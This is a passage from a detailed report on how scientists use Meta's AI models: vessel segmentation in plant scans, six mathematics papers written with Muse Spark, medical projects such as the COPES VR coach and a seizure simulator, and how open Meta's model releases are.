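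SAM 3 scored only 0.06 on the same test, apparently without fine-tuning, so the score shows how badly it needs fine-tuning, not that DINOv3 is the better model. Even after fine-tuning, SAM 3 confused water-filled vessels with similar-looking fibres, so the pipeline uses DINOv3 as a filter. The team made SAM 3 mark too many vessels because DINOv3 can remove false ones but can't add any that SAM 3 missed.

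The scores may be somewhat too high. TomoBank's *Grapevine Petiole*, a public collection of such scans with masks made by experts, has 14 scans from only two drying sequences. With so few plants, training and test images could easily come from the same stalk, the same problem as overlap between patients. Because the scans are public, outsiders can test the models with a stricter split.

Meta says marking the vessels used to take an expert a month for each point in time and now takes 15 minutes. The computing times support the second figure, since across 15 scans the stages add up to about nine minutes at each of two supercomputing centres, which leaves several minutes for other delays. But the comparison leaves out the expert hours that went into the training masks and any time scientists spend correcting the results. A laboratory with hundreds of similar scans therefore saves much more time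 than one with a single unusual sample.

Meta also mentions 300 Nvidia A100 processors. Chong and colleagues used fewer in their tests, about 160 at one centre and 32 at the other. For one 9-gigabyte scan, they found that SAM 3 took 59 minutes on one machine with four processors and six minutes on 32 such machines. Using more than 32 didn't help. A university group with a single machine could therefore process a scan in a little over an hour. It couldn't see results while the experiment was running, but it would still save weeks of work.

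The model's openness mattered in practice because the national laboratories keep unpublished data on government computers and do not send them to outside cloud services, which rules out any model that runs only on a company's servers. The team also had to fine-tune the weights, because SAM 3 failed on the vessels without it. The speed and accuracy are well documented for one kind of plant tissue, but Meta's account includes no new finding about how vines survive drought.

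SYNAPS-I has since moved from analysing images to choosing which ones to take. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *SYNAPS-I* (2026) describes an experiment in which software examined X-ray images of a complex sample as they arrived, picked out the interesting regions and scanned them again in more detail, with no human involved. Scientists get limited hours on these X-ray machines, so this could help them more than faster analysis afterwards. Mistakes would also be more serious, because a scientist can redraw a bad outline of a vessel later but can't get back hours spent scanning the wrong part of a sample.

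## Published proofs: six mathematics papers written with Muse Spark

The evidence for Meta's chemistry, brain and vision models consists mostly of average scores, which leave any single answer uncertain. A mathematical proof, by contrast, is a chain of steps from accepted facts to a conclusion. Anyone who confirms every step knows that the conclusion is true, whether a person or a chatbot wrote the proof.

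On 2 October 2026 Meta released six mathematics papers that mathematicians had written with Muse Spark, its general-purpose language model. Meta says five of them answer open research questions. Public sources don't show whether anyone presented the papers at the summit.

Meta had used AI in mathematics before. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* describes an October 2024 result on a problem about a century old. Meta had trained the model behind that result for a single task, finding functions that show whether a system is stable. Muse Spark is a general-purpose assistant that also answers everyday questions, such as ones about recipes.

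### How the mathematicians worked

The mathematicians worked for several months through the ordinary chat page at meta.ai, using Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.2 in Thinking Mode, a setting for longer reasoning. They had no special research software and didn't need the model's weights. For each paper, one team guided the research and a second group reviewed it. The papers mark which passages a person mainly drafted and which the model did.

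Muse Spark's share of the work varied a lot, according to Antipov's (2026) article for the Russian news site SecurityLab, *Задачу выбрал человек. Контрпример нашёл ИИ. Проверили математики* ("A human chose the problem, AI found the counterexample, mathematicians checked"). In group theory, the model wrote a program that found a counterexample. In number theory, it drafted three technical sections, which the mathematicians then corrected.

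| Field | Question | Answer | Was it still open on 2 October? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | How many random points can one ellipsoid pass through? | About d²/4 in d dimensions | No, three other teams had posted proofs in August |
| Differential equations | Must a certain kind of self-focusing wave collapse? | Yes, if it is symmetric and has negative energy | Apparently yes, since 2015 |
| Group theory | Is every "semiabelian" group also "monomial"? | No | No, another AI agent had reported a counterexample on 16 September |
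| Algebra | Does the lack of one kind of element make an evolution algebra "solvable"? | No | No, outside researchers had also found counterexamples |
| Optimization | Antipov names only the field | Meta counts it as answered | Unclear |
| Number theory and physics | How does number theory connect with p-adic string theory? | A new connection | Apparently not one of the five open questions |

The probability question is easiest to picture in a plane. An ellipse centred at the origin has the equation ax² + bxy + cy² = 1. Each point on the curve gives one equation for a, b and c, so three points normally determine them. The points (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) give x² − 0.25xy + 0.25y² = 1, which is an ellipse. But if (3, 3) replaces (1, 1), b is about −1.14 and the curve is a hyperbola, which extends to infinity.

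Fitting the surface in d dimensions means choosing d(d + 1)/2 numbers, or 5,050 when d is 100, so counting unknowns alone would allow about 5,000 points. Requiring the surface to be a closed ellipsoid roughly halves the limit, to d²/4, or 2,500. Maillard and Bandeira's *Exact threshold for approximate ellipsoid fitting of random points* (2023) had already found the threshold for ellipsoids that pass close to the points. Aykut Arslan's paper with Muse Spark proves it for ellipsoids that pass exactly through them, and leaves open what happens right at the threshold.

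Three other teams published first. *The sharp SAT/UNSAT phase transition in random ellipsoid fitting* (Misiakiewicz and Wen, 2026) also shows that below the threshold there is an ellipsoid that isn't extremely stretched in any direction. *Sharp Phase Transition for Ellipsoid Fitting* (De la Cerda, Potechin and colleagues, 2026) builds the ellipsoid by repeated correction. *Universality and sharp thresholds for ellipsoid fitting* (Koehler and Sohn, 2026) extends the result to other kinds of random points. Meta cites all three papers and says the four teams worked independently.

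A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. In an abelian group, the order of the operations makes no difference. Semiabelian groups can be built from abelian groups by certain steps. They matter because mathematicians have used them to solve cases of an old problem about the symmetries of equations, as in Kisilevsky, Neftin and Sonn's *On the minimal ramification problem for semiabelian groups* (2009). In a monomial group, every basic way of writing the operations as tables of numbers has a version with only one non-zero entry in each row and column. M. Kida conjectured in 2024 that every finite semiabelian group is monomial. Muse Spark's program, written for the algebra system GAP, found a counterexample.

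The number theory paper uses p-adic numbers, which count as close if their difference is divisible by a high power of a prime p. With p = 5, 1 and 626 are close because they differ by 5⁴. Physicists have built a simplified string theory on these numbers. *One-loop p-adic string theory and the Néron local height function* (2026) shows that a quantity from this theory equals one that number theorists use to measure the complexity of points on a curve. Meta's paper probably belongs to this line of work.

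### A counterexample that a reader can check

The algebra paper is about evolution algebras, which come from models of heredity. Such an algebra has a few basic elements, say a, b and c. The product of any two different ones is zero, so only their squares have to be defined.

Hu and Wen (2026), in *Idempotent-free non-solvable evolution algebras over ℂ*, disprove what appears to be the same conjecture, that every algebra with no non-zero idempotent is solvable. An idempotent is an element that equals its own square, as 1 does in ordinary arithmetic. An algebra is solvable if multiplying its elements together, then multiplying combinations of the results, and so on, eventually leaves only zero. A non-zero idempotent makes this impossible because it reappears at every stage.

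This small algebra is enough to disprove it:

a² = −a − c, b² = 2b + 2c, c² = a + c

Any element has the form x = pa + qb + rc, and its square is:

x² = (r² − p²)a + 2q²b + (r² − p² + 2q²)c

If x² = x, then p = r² − p², q = 2q² and r = p + q. So q is either 0 or ½. If q is 0, then r = p, so p and r are also 0. If q is ½, then r² − p² = p + ¼, which can't equal p. Therefore the only idempotent is zero.

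The algebra isn't solvable either. Every product is a linear combination of u = a + c and v = b + c. Since uv = u and v² = u + 2v, products of these combinations span the same space, so taking products repeatedly never reaches zero.

A reader who knows school algebra can check this in a few minutes. A correct counterexample may still be a modest achievement. Hu and Wen point out that their algebra belongs to a type already in a published classification. The conjecture may have gone unrefuted mainly because it was new and few people had tested it.

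Reviewers can overlook gaps in a proof, especially a long one. Lean, a proof-checking program, reduces this risk by verifying every step of a proof written in its formal language, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra*, by Araújo, Hůla and colleagues, describes a project in which people chose the targets, AI agents searched for proofs and Lean checked them. The project certified results for more than 17,000 small algebraic systems, with about 1,100 human prompts over three months.

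Asking another chatbot to check a result is a poor substitute for checking it in Lean. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about equations (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). The blogger minimaxir (2026) then asked twelve models to check the counterexample. Seven, including Muse Spark 1.1, confirmed it, but five wrongly rejected it.

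Meta's stated procedure relies on human reviewers. Human review is probably enough for the two counterexamples, which a computer algebra system can test directly. Formal checking would help more with the ellipsoid and wave papers, whose arguments are long.

### The collapsing wave in detail

Leonard Dinh's paper studies an equation inspired by laser physics, in which a wave tends to focus itself. In N dimensions the equation is:

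i ∂u/∂t = Δ²u − |u|^(8/N) u

The wave's intensity at each point is |u|². The term Δ²u, which involves fourth derivatives, spreads the wave out, and the last term pulls it together. Two quantities stay constant over time, the total intensity and the energy:

E = ½ ∫|Δu|² − N/(2N + 8) ∫|u|^(2 + 8/N)

Squeezing the wave to half its width while keeping the total intensity the same multiplies both parts of the energy by 16, so neither effect outgrows the other. This exact balance makes the equation hard. Negative energy means the pull is stronger than the spreading.

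A short proof shows that a wave with negative energy collapses in the ordinary Schrödinger version of this equation. The wave's spread follows a downward curve such as 8 − 2t², which reaches zero at t = 2. Spread can't be negative, so the solution must break down by then. The version with fourth derivatives has no such formula, as Nguyen and Dinh (2026) explain in *Nonradial Finite-Time Blow-up for the Mass-Critical Inhomogeneous Biharmonic NLS*. (Their Dinh is Van Duong Dinh, a different mathematician.) In 2015 Boulenger and Lenzmann found a partial replacement, but it didn't rule out a symmetric wave growing ever more concentrated without collapsing. Computer simulations in 2002 had suggested that such a wave would collapse.

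Leonard Dinh chose the problem and the key proof ideas. Muse Spark helped him work through calculations, test possible arguments and revise the proof. Meta does not say which arguments failed, or how many.

The central idea, however, is public. In *Finite-Time Blow-up for the Radial Mass-Critical Fractional Nonlinear Schrödinger Equation*, Nguyen and Dinh (2026) say that Leonard Dinh used a close relative of a method from their own August paper, *Finite-time blow-up for the four-dimensional mass-critical quadratic nonlinear Schrödinger system*. In outline, the method has four steps:

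1. Measure the wave's net outward flow, M, giving each point a weight such as x·exp(−(|x|/R)⁴). This weight grows with distance near the centre and fades away beyond a large radius R.
2. Show that negative energy makes M fall all the time, and that it falls faster when a second quantity, D, is large. D measures how sharply the wave varies, with more weight on points away from the centre.
3. Show that M can only be very negative if D is very large.
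4. Combine these facts. If y = −M, then y eventually grows at least as fast as a constant times y^k, where k is greater than 1.

Growth of this kind becomes infinite in a finite time. If y′ = y² and y starts at 1, then y = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Exponential growth, y′ = y, stays finite at all times. M has to stay finite for as long as the wave exists, so the wave must collapse.

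The weight usually used before was exactly x throughout a large ball around the centre, so points inside the ball contributed nothing to D, even though the wave was concentrating there. With the exponential weight, a point halfway to R contributes about 6% of its full value (1 − exp(−(½)⁴) ≈ 0.06), which is enough to make the argument work.

Leonard Dinh's proof covers waves that are symmetric around a centre, in two or more dimensions. Symmetry helps because a ring or shell far from the centre has to spread its intensity over a large area, so it can't be very tall. Nguyen and Dinh's September proof doesn't require symmetry, but it applies to a different equation, in which the pull weakens with distance. The problem still seems to be open for asymmetric waves in the original equation.

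Two mathematicians, Fazel Hadadifard and Salem Selim, reviewed the proof and helped refine it, so they were not entirely independent referees. Better evidence comes from Nguyen and Dinh, who work outside Meta on the same kind of equation. In September they wrote that Leonard Dinh had obtained the result independently and that it settles the 2015 question for symmetric waves. In November they extended the exponential method to yet another equation. They don't report checking Leonard Dinh's proof line by line, but they know the method well enough to have a good chance of noticing a serious mistake.

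### What six successes leave unknown

Six correct proofs don't show how often Muse Spark is useful, because Meta doesn't say how many problems the mathematicians tried. If they solved six out of eight, the model would be a remarkably useful research tool, but if they tried 200, most of their time with it produced no paper.

How much the model contributed is also hard to determine, because nobody tested how similar mathematicians would do on similar problems without it. Other people solved at least three of the five open questions at around the same time, so those questions were within reach of current methods. Antipov found no public claim that any of the papers is wrong, and concluded that the dispute was over novelty rather than correctness.

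In September 2026, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label to *Open Problems*, its public list of unsolved problems, for cases where AI was instrumental but did not work alone. The wave paper might not qualify, because its key ideas came from Dinh. The group theory paper has a stronger case, though a mathematician who knows GAP could have written a similar search by hand.

OpenAI has been more open about its failures, at least recently. When it announced ten results in August, it said each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that it didn't say how many failed attempts had cost as much. On 6 October, four days after Meta's post, OpenAI released 372 more results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems and counted 63% of the 372 results as full solutions, which is about 234, or 6% of the problems tried. By 10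 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Lean had checked 42% of the 372, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### The scale of other companies' results

Meta's papers are a small part of what AI did in mathematics in 2026. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Dinh's paper is also about breakdown in finite time, but in an equation that far fewer people study.

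In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, compared with an earlier record of four in a whole year. Kida's conjecture, by contrast, was only two years old when Muse Spark's program refuted it.

At least two of Meta's five answers are counterexamples. djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, and Leech and colleagues report 21% for OpenAI's October release. Five papers are too few to show that Muse Spark depends unusually heavily on counterexamples, but they also don't show the same breadth as OpenAI's results.

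### The Fields medallists' objection

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and colleagues accept that AI can solve major problems. They argue that solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want, and that the race to solve problems harms the field.

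Tao had described the danger a week earlier, in a post that eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* summarizes. He imagined a company using enormous computing power to solve Navier–Stokes in private. Mathematics would gain almost nothing, because nobody outside the company would see the failed approaches and partial ideas that people usually learn from.

Proofs that arrive this way can still lead to understanding. One of OpenAI's August results settled a long-standing open problem by proving that "non-sofic" groups exist. Thom (2026), in *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, found that his own work with Gábor Kun played a decisive part in the proof, and within days he explained the ideas to other mathematicians. But this took an expert who already knew the theory. After AI settled a century-old hypothesis in November, Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated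 solution*, asked whether anyone would ever understand the solution.

Meta's method addresses much of the objection. People chose the problems, and each paper has named mathematicians who can explain the argument and who credit earlier work. The mathematician David Roberts, posting as theHigherGeometer (2026), called this "a very different kind of achievement" from OpenAI's reported attempt to solve Navier–Stokes by pasting in the official problem statement, a claim he considers false. Meta says in its post that its goal "wasn't to mass-produce papers". The post appeared three weeks after the declaration, so this wording may be partly a reply, but the work had begun months before.

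Still, Meta's post opens with its models' Olympiad medals and presents open problems as the next challenge, which is close to the benchmark thinking that the medallists criticize. Meta's stated principles also don't include publishing the conversations with Muse Spark. OpenAI did little better, releasing the prompts for only ten of its 372 results. Other mathematicians could learn from full conversations which approaches failed and where the model misled someone. Meta's mathematicians worked in ordinary chats, so with their permission it could easily publish the transcripts alongside the papers.

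## Case reports: medical projects with Meta's partners

Most of Meta's medical partnerships have not yet produced anything a reader could check. The public knows about them mainly from two Meta press releases, one in October on the university grants and one in November on three projects. One of the three, Wolfgang Pernice's work on rare diseases at Columbia, is supported by published benchmark scores. The other two are a virtual-reality coach for doctors in Louisiana and a seizure simulator in Paris, and Meta reports no results for either.

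### COPES: coaching doctors in virtual reality

A doctor putting a catheter into a large vein in the neck holds an ultrasound probe in one hand and steers a needle with the other while watching the screen. A slip can puncture an artery or a lung. Doctors traditionally learned such procedures by watching a few and then doing them on patients under supervision. Mannequins and virtual reality let trainees make their first mistakes without harming patients, but someone still has to tell them what they are doing wrong, and experienced doctors have little time for it. Trainees get even less structured practice in talking to the patient and the rest of the team.

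COPES is an experimental coaching platform for Meta's Quest 3 headset. Peter DeBlieux, an emergency physician at Louisiana State University, leads its development. According to Meta, COPES is meant to assess trainees in real time, adapt its guidance to them and give personal feedback on their technique, communication, clinical reasoning and decisions.

Meta doesn't explain how Muse Glimmer, SAM 3, DINOv3 and its other models divide the work in COPES, but their abilities suggest an arrangement like this:

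1. The headset tracks the trainee's head and hands during the procedure.
2. SAM 3 outlines hands and instruments in the camera images. A small classifier uses DINOv3's embeddings to identify the current stage, such as cleaning the skin or inserting the needle.
3. Muse Glimmer, a language model, compares the stages and the trainee's words to the patient with a checklist.
4. It gives a short hint during the procedure or a longer review afterwards.

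A virtual needle would not need the second step, because the software that draws the needle already has its position. SAM 3 and DINOv3 would be more useful if trainees practised on a real mannequin, which the Quest 3 can show through its cameras.

The feedback is probably the hardest part to get right. A language model can praise a bad technique in convincing terms, and a beginner can't tell. An early test could have experienced doctors mark recordings of trainees and compare their marks with COPES's. Simple agreement would be a misleading score. If trainees do a step correctly 90% of the time, software that always answers "correct" will agree with the doctors 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

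κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the software that always answers "correct", both kinds of agreement are 0.9, so κ is zero. Perfect agreement gives 1.

Louisiana State built a similar trainer with its emergency medicine department in 2023 and 2024. *Middle Line Procedure Surgical Training in VR* (Jamerson, 2024) describes the trainer, which simulates a two-handed, ultrasound-guided neck procedure. It is unclear whether COPES builds on that work.

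### What a trial of COPES would need

Trainees improve with practice whether or not software coaches them, so higher scores after a month with COPES would be weak evidence that its coaching works. A fair trial would randomly assign trainees to two groups that use the same headset and practice the same virtual procedure for the same number of hours, with only one group getting the AI's coaching.

The outcome should be measured independently of COPES, because people who train with COPES will learn what its software rewards. It could be whether each trainee places a catheter correctly on the first attempt a month later, either on a mannequin or, under close supervision, on a patient. The examiners shouldn't know which group the trainee was in.

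A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups. The factor 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The rates below are assumptions for illustration:

| Outcome | Without coaching | With coaching | People per group |
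|---|---|---|---|
| Success at first attempt, large benefit | 70% | 85% | 118 |
| Success at first attempt, small benefit | 70% | 75% | about 1,250 |
| Serious complication | 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |

A trial with about 240 trainees could therefore detect a large improvement in skill, but it would be far too small to show that fewer patients come to harm. One hospital may take only a dozen or two new emergency doctors a year, so several hospitals would have to take part. That would have the advantage of testing COPES on people who don't know its developers.

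Meta also says the models could help train staff in low-resource settings. A hospital with no instructor might benefit from a coach that is clearly worse than a good human teacher. A trial in Louisiana couldn't show whether it would. That would take a second trial in the kind of hospital Meta has in mind, comparing the coach with whatever training the staff there normally get.

### Simulating seizures to find their source

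In an epileptic seizure, large groups of neurons fire in abnormal synchrony. Most epilepsy drugs act on ion channels, the pores through which charged particles enter and leave a neuron. But EBRAINS's *How The Virtual Brain can help patients with epilepsy* explains that many patients have severe side effects or keep having seizures. Some of them can have surgery to remove the tissue where the seizures start, or brain stimulation, in which an implanted device interrupts seizures with electrical pulses.

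Both treatments depend on finding the right place in the brain. If the surgeon removes too little, the seizures continue, and if the surgeon removes too much, the patient may lose some memory, speech or movement. Doctors usually begin with a scan and with electrodes on the scalp. If these don't agree, they may put thin electrodes into the brain and wait for a seizure, often for days. Each electrode mainly records the tissue around it, so the doctors need a good guess about the source before placing them.

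Focal cortical dysplasia, a patch of abnormally developed brain, is a leading cause of drug-resistant epilepsy and is sometimes visible on an MRI scan. Meta's statement that epilepsy "can't be directly visualized in brain images" is therefore too broad if it includes the causes of epilepsy. ScienceBlog's *AI algorithm that detects brain abnormalities could help cure epilepsy* describes software that finds such patches. A team led by University College London developed it using scans of more than 1,000 patients from 22 epilepsy centres. A simulator would be most valuable when even software like this finds nothing abnormal in a patient's scans.

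Pierre Bourdillon, of the Rothschild Foundation Hospital in Paris, is developing a tool that simulates seizures starting in different regions of the brain. The doctor would pick the simulation that best matches the patient, and the region where it starts would become the leading hypothesis for where the patient's seizures begin.

Meta doesn't say how the matching would work. One simple method is to compare when the seizure reaches each electrode in the patient and in each simulation. In this invented example, a patient has three electrodes, and the software has simulated seizures starting in three regions. Times are in seconds, and the error is the sum of the squared differences between the simulated times and the patient's.

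| Seizure | Electrode 1 | Electrode 2 | Electrode 3 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's | 1 | 3 | 9 | |
| Simulated from region A | 0 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Simulated from region B | 4 | 0 | 5 | 34 |
| Simulated from region C | 2 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Region B is clearly wrong, but A and C fit equally well. This is common when locating brain activity, because different sources can produce very similar recordings. The simulations would still be useful if they showed the doctors where to put a fourth electrode so that a seizure from A would reach it much sooner than one from C. Reporting only A would be harmful, because it would hide the fact that C fits equally well.

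Bourdillon's projects use Meta's NeuralSet, Brain2Qwerty version 2, TRIBE v2 and DINOv3. NeuralSet is clearly useful for matching patients' recordings to the times of their seizures. TRIBE v2's role is less clear, because nothing in its training on films and stories resembles a seizure. The team could perhaps use it to represent normal brain activity, or reuse parts of its design and train them on patients' recordings. Brain2Qwerty may serve a second aim that Meta mentions, helping to restore speech and movement after brain injuries.

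An older method of simulating seizures, the Virtual Epileptic Patient, builds a separate model for each person from brain scans and electrical recordings, including recordings from implanted electrodes. According to Freethink, doctors can use the model to identify the likely source of the seizures and then simulate the effect of an operation. A clinical trial called EPINOV, which began in June 2019, enrolled 365 patients at 11 French hospitals to test whether this improves the results of surgery. By the formula above, a trial would need about 166 people per group, or 332 in all, to detect a rise in seizure-free patients from 50% to 65%. EPINOV is therefore about the right size to detect a benefit this large, if most of its patients have surgery.

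If Bourdillon's tool works from a ready-made library of simulations, as Meta's description suggests, it could be quicker to use than a model built for each patient. It might also fit each patient less well, because connections between brain regions differ from person to person, especially after an injury or an earlier operation. The team would eventually have to show an advantage over both the Virtual Epileptic Patient and doctors who use no simulation.

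The team could first test the software on past patients whose seizures stopped after surgery. They would give it only the recordings from before the operation and check whether it picks a place inside the tissue that the surgeon removed. The patients' recovery is good evidence that this tissue included the source of the seizures or something essential to them. But the more tissue the surgeon removed, the easier it is to hit by chance. If the surgeon removed a tenth of the brain's surface, a random guess would land inside it about 10% of the time, so the team should compare the software's hit rate with that of random guesses for the same patients.

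### The five-university grants

The October grants are for research that uses Meta's models in medicine, physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and mathematics. Besides the $2 million, Meta offers its latest models and direct collaboration with its researchers, and the medical projects also use its glasses and headsets. The announcement gives these examples:

| Institution | Project | Stage |
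|---|---|---|
| Louisiana State University | Eyes-On, a camera system that watches infants' breathing tubes | Proof of concept published |
| Indiana University | Conversation software for people with dementia | In development |
| Ohio State University College of Medicine | Predicting a type of heart failure | In development |
| Caltech | None named | |
| UTHealth Houston | None named | |

Louisiana State lists five projects across four campuses, more than the table shows, in a release carried by Targeted News Service on 28 October. One is the infant project. The other four are meant to tell patients what to expect after surgery, alert staff to falls, improve cancer care and train doctors in virtual reality. The virtual reality project is most likely COPES. If the university received an equal fifth of the $2 million, its projects would average about $80,000 each, roughly the cost of one junior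 researcher for a year. That could pay for a prototype but is unlikely to cover a clinical trial.

**Eyes-On.** Michael Dunham's team at Louisiana State is developing a bedside camera system that would detect a displaced tracheostomy tube, or other signs of distress, in babies. The tube carries air through an opening in the neck directly into the windpipe. Because the air bypasses their vocal cords, babies can't cry for help if the tube comes out, and staff can't watch every baby all the time. The team is exploring SAM for tracking the tube from frame to frame. The system is designed to run on a computer near the bed, so it could work without an internet connection, and video of a sick child need not leave the hospital.

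The system has to be very reliable. A camera that checks the tube once a second makes 86,400 checks a day. If 0.1% of them raised a false alarm, nurses would get about 86 false alarms per baby per day and would soon stop reacting. Requiring several bad images in a row before sounding an alarm would help a lot, but not if a blanket covered the tube for an hour. It would also delay the alarm when the tube really has moved. A useful report on Eyes-On would therefore give how many false alarms occur per day and how long the system takes to notice a displaced tube.

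**Dementia.** People with dementia may pause for a long time, lose a word or repeat a question, and ordinary voice assistants handle this badly. An assistant that treats two seconds of silence as the end of a sentence will keep interrupting them. David Crandall at Indiana University wants to analyse conversations with older adults who have dementia and use the results to help chatbots and social robots adapt to each person. Meta describes the project as a test of whether AI can become sensitive to these differences, so a negative result would also be informative. Longer conversations wouldn't necessarily be a sign of success, since people might talk longer to a robot because they enjoy it or because it keeps misunderstanding them.

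**Heart failure.** The Ohio State project concerns heart failure with preserved ejection fraction (HFpEF), in which the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood but is usually too stiff to fill properly. According to Meta, HFpEF accounts for about half of all heart failure, and doctors often recognize it late because its symptoms resemble those of obesity and other common conditions. AI researcher Yuan Xue leads the project with cardiologist Yuchi Han and fellow AI researcher Xia Ning.

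They want to predict a patient's future risk from abdominal CT scans that doctors ordered for other reasons, medical records and, where available, electrocardiograms. Many patients will lack one of these, so the team is designing the model to work with missing inputs. A common way to do this is to hide some inputs at random during training, so that the model learns to predict from the rest.

Missing data can also make the model seem more useful than it is. Doctors order an electrocardiogram when they are already worried about a patient's heart, so simply having had one may predict heart failure. The model could score well by picking up doctors' existing suspicions, but its purpose is to find patients whom nobody suspects. The team could check for this by reporting accuracy separately for people without an electrocardiogram. Even an accurate prediction would help only if doctors then did something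 that delayed the illness.

Meta's announcement includes no explicit conditions on publishing results, sharing data or owning inventions, though the grant agreements may well do so. But the money is for research "that uses our models", so a team that found a rival's model worked better would be in an awkward position.

Other companies also attach conditions to their support. In *We're announcing the 12 recipients of our AI for Science fund*, Google says it expects the winners' work to lead to open-source datasets and solutions. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) describes a programme that gives researchers free credits for its model, Claude, which they can't use on competitors' models. Google's approach looks the most useful to other scientists, since they can use an open dataset with any model.

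### Assistive robots and the value of a single case

The University of Pittsburgh is working on assistive robots, which help disabled people with everyday tasks. Meta's *Reimagining Independence*, published in July 2026, presents this work as an application of SAM and DINO. If a user asks a robot arm for a cup, the robot has to find the cup among the other things on the table, determine which pixels belong to it, combine them with distance measurements and choose where to grip. SAM can outline the cup, and DINO's embeddings can help the robot recognize an unfamiliar cup or find its handle. Neither model moves the arm or decides how hard to squeeze, so good scores on image tests wouldn't show that the robot can serve a drink.

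Even a few users could provide good evidence that the robot helps. A case report is a doctor's account of one or a few patients, without a comparison group. Such reports are usually weak evidence because the patients might have improved anyway. But someone who has been unable to lift a cup for years will not start doing so by chance. If that person can now drink without help whenever they want, the robot is the only plausible explanation. The typing implant of Jude and colleagues is convincing for the same reason, although only two people tested it.

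The report would still have to include the failures. If a robot succeeds at each step, such as picking up the cup, in 80% of attempts, and a drink takes five steps, it will complete all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A short video of one success would look the same whether the success rate per step was 80% or 99%. For daily use, the important numbers are how often the user completes a whole task, how long it takes and how often a carer has to step in.

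Most of Meta's other medical projects don't have this advantage. Trainee doctors improve without COPES, some epilepsy operations succeed without a simulator, and most people whom a model labels as low-risk would have stayed healthy anyway. For these projects, a user's satisfaction is a reason to run a trial but only weak evidence that the tool works.

### Meta's interest and its partners' independence

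Meta sells the Quest 3 headset that COPES runs on, and it makes the glasses that some of the grant projects use. In July 2026 it gave a separate $2 million to projects that use its AI glasses. CultureMap Houston's *Meta picks Houston nonprofit for innovative AI Glasses grant* (2026) reports that one recipient, Easter Seals Greater Houston, will study whether the glasses make life easier for disabled people. The question is worth studying, but a favourable answer would also help Meta advertise the glasses. Meta's commercial interest doesn't mean that the researchers will bend their results. In drug research, however, company-funded studies report favourable results more often than others do, partly because of choices that look harmless, such as comparing a product with a weak alternative.

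Meta says its partners are "independently adapting our models for their own investigational research". This probably means that the researchers choose their own questions and run their own projects, though they can still have ties to the company. Meta funds some of them and offers to work with them directly, and Bourdillon's hospital had worked with FAIR before. The hospital may also have the trained weights of Brain2Qwerty version 2, which don't appear to be public.

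The partners have said little in public about their independence. Louisiana State headlined its release "LSU Joins Meta's Open Science Effort", which is closer to Meta's description of the programme than to an outsider's. Universities normally insist on the right to publish whatever they find, and these five may have done so, but confirming it would require seeing the agreements.

*Medical Research with Meta Muse* (Ashoo, 2026) describes how a team of doctors used Muse and a database of medical records to write ten research papers, each in less than two weeks. Ashoo, a physician, has been the most candid about ties to Meta, disclosing that he or she works for the company, that Meta paid for the project, and that the account "isn't meant as an independent evaluation".

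Other researchers with access to the same records could repeat the analyses in the ten papers, which is an advantage over COPES and the seizure simulator. Repeating them would be worthwhile because a team whose model produces a paper in two weeks can try many questions on one database, and about one in 20 tests of a non-existent effect will look significant by chance. The papers are also observational, so even a solid link between a drug and a better outcome may only reflect which patients got the drug.

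## Comparing open and closed models as tools for science

The summit's premise was that open models serve science better than closed ones, which people can use only through a company's website or servers. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, for example by giving open models to some research groups and closed models to similar groups, then comparing what they produced. The evidence is all indirect, and the most useful evidence is about which results depended on having a model's weights.

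### What Meta releases

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) requires an open source AI system to come with its weights, the code for training and running it, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. The licence must also let people use, study, change and share the system for any purpose. An open-weight model only has to come with its weights.

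Hardly any well-known model meets the full definition. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data information that the OSI asks for. Mozilla also gives a counterexample, a model that a public consortium in Switzerland released with its data and training code.

Meta's releases vary a lot:

| Model | Weights | Code | Training data | Main limits in the licence |
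|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No harmful uses such as weapons |
| DINOv3 | Yes | Yes | No | No military, nuclear or weapons work |
| SAM 3 | Yes | Yes | Mostly no, but Meta released test sets | No military, nuclear or weapons work |
| Brain2Qwerty | Apparently not | Yes | Version 1 recordings only | No trained model to license |
| Muse Spark Open | Yes | For running and fine-tuning | No | No military or critical infrastructure use, plus commercial terms |

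UMA comes closest to open source in the OSI's sense, because FAIR published the DFT calculations used to train it. But the OSI doesn't accept a licence that bans any field of use. The licences of all four downloadable models in the table do, so none of the models would qualify as open source even if Meta released everything else. People also have to request access and accept Meta's terms before downloading UMA, DINOv3 or SAM 3.

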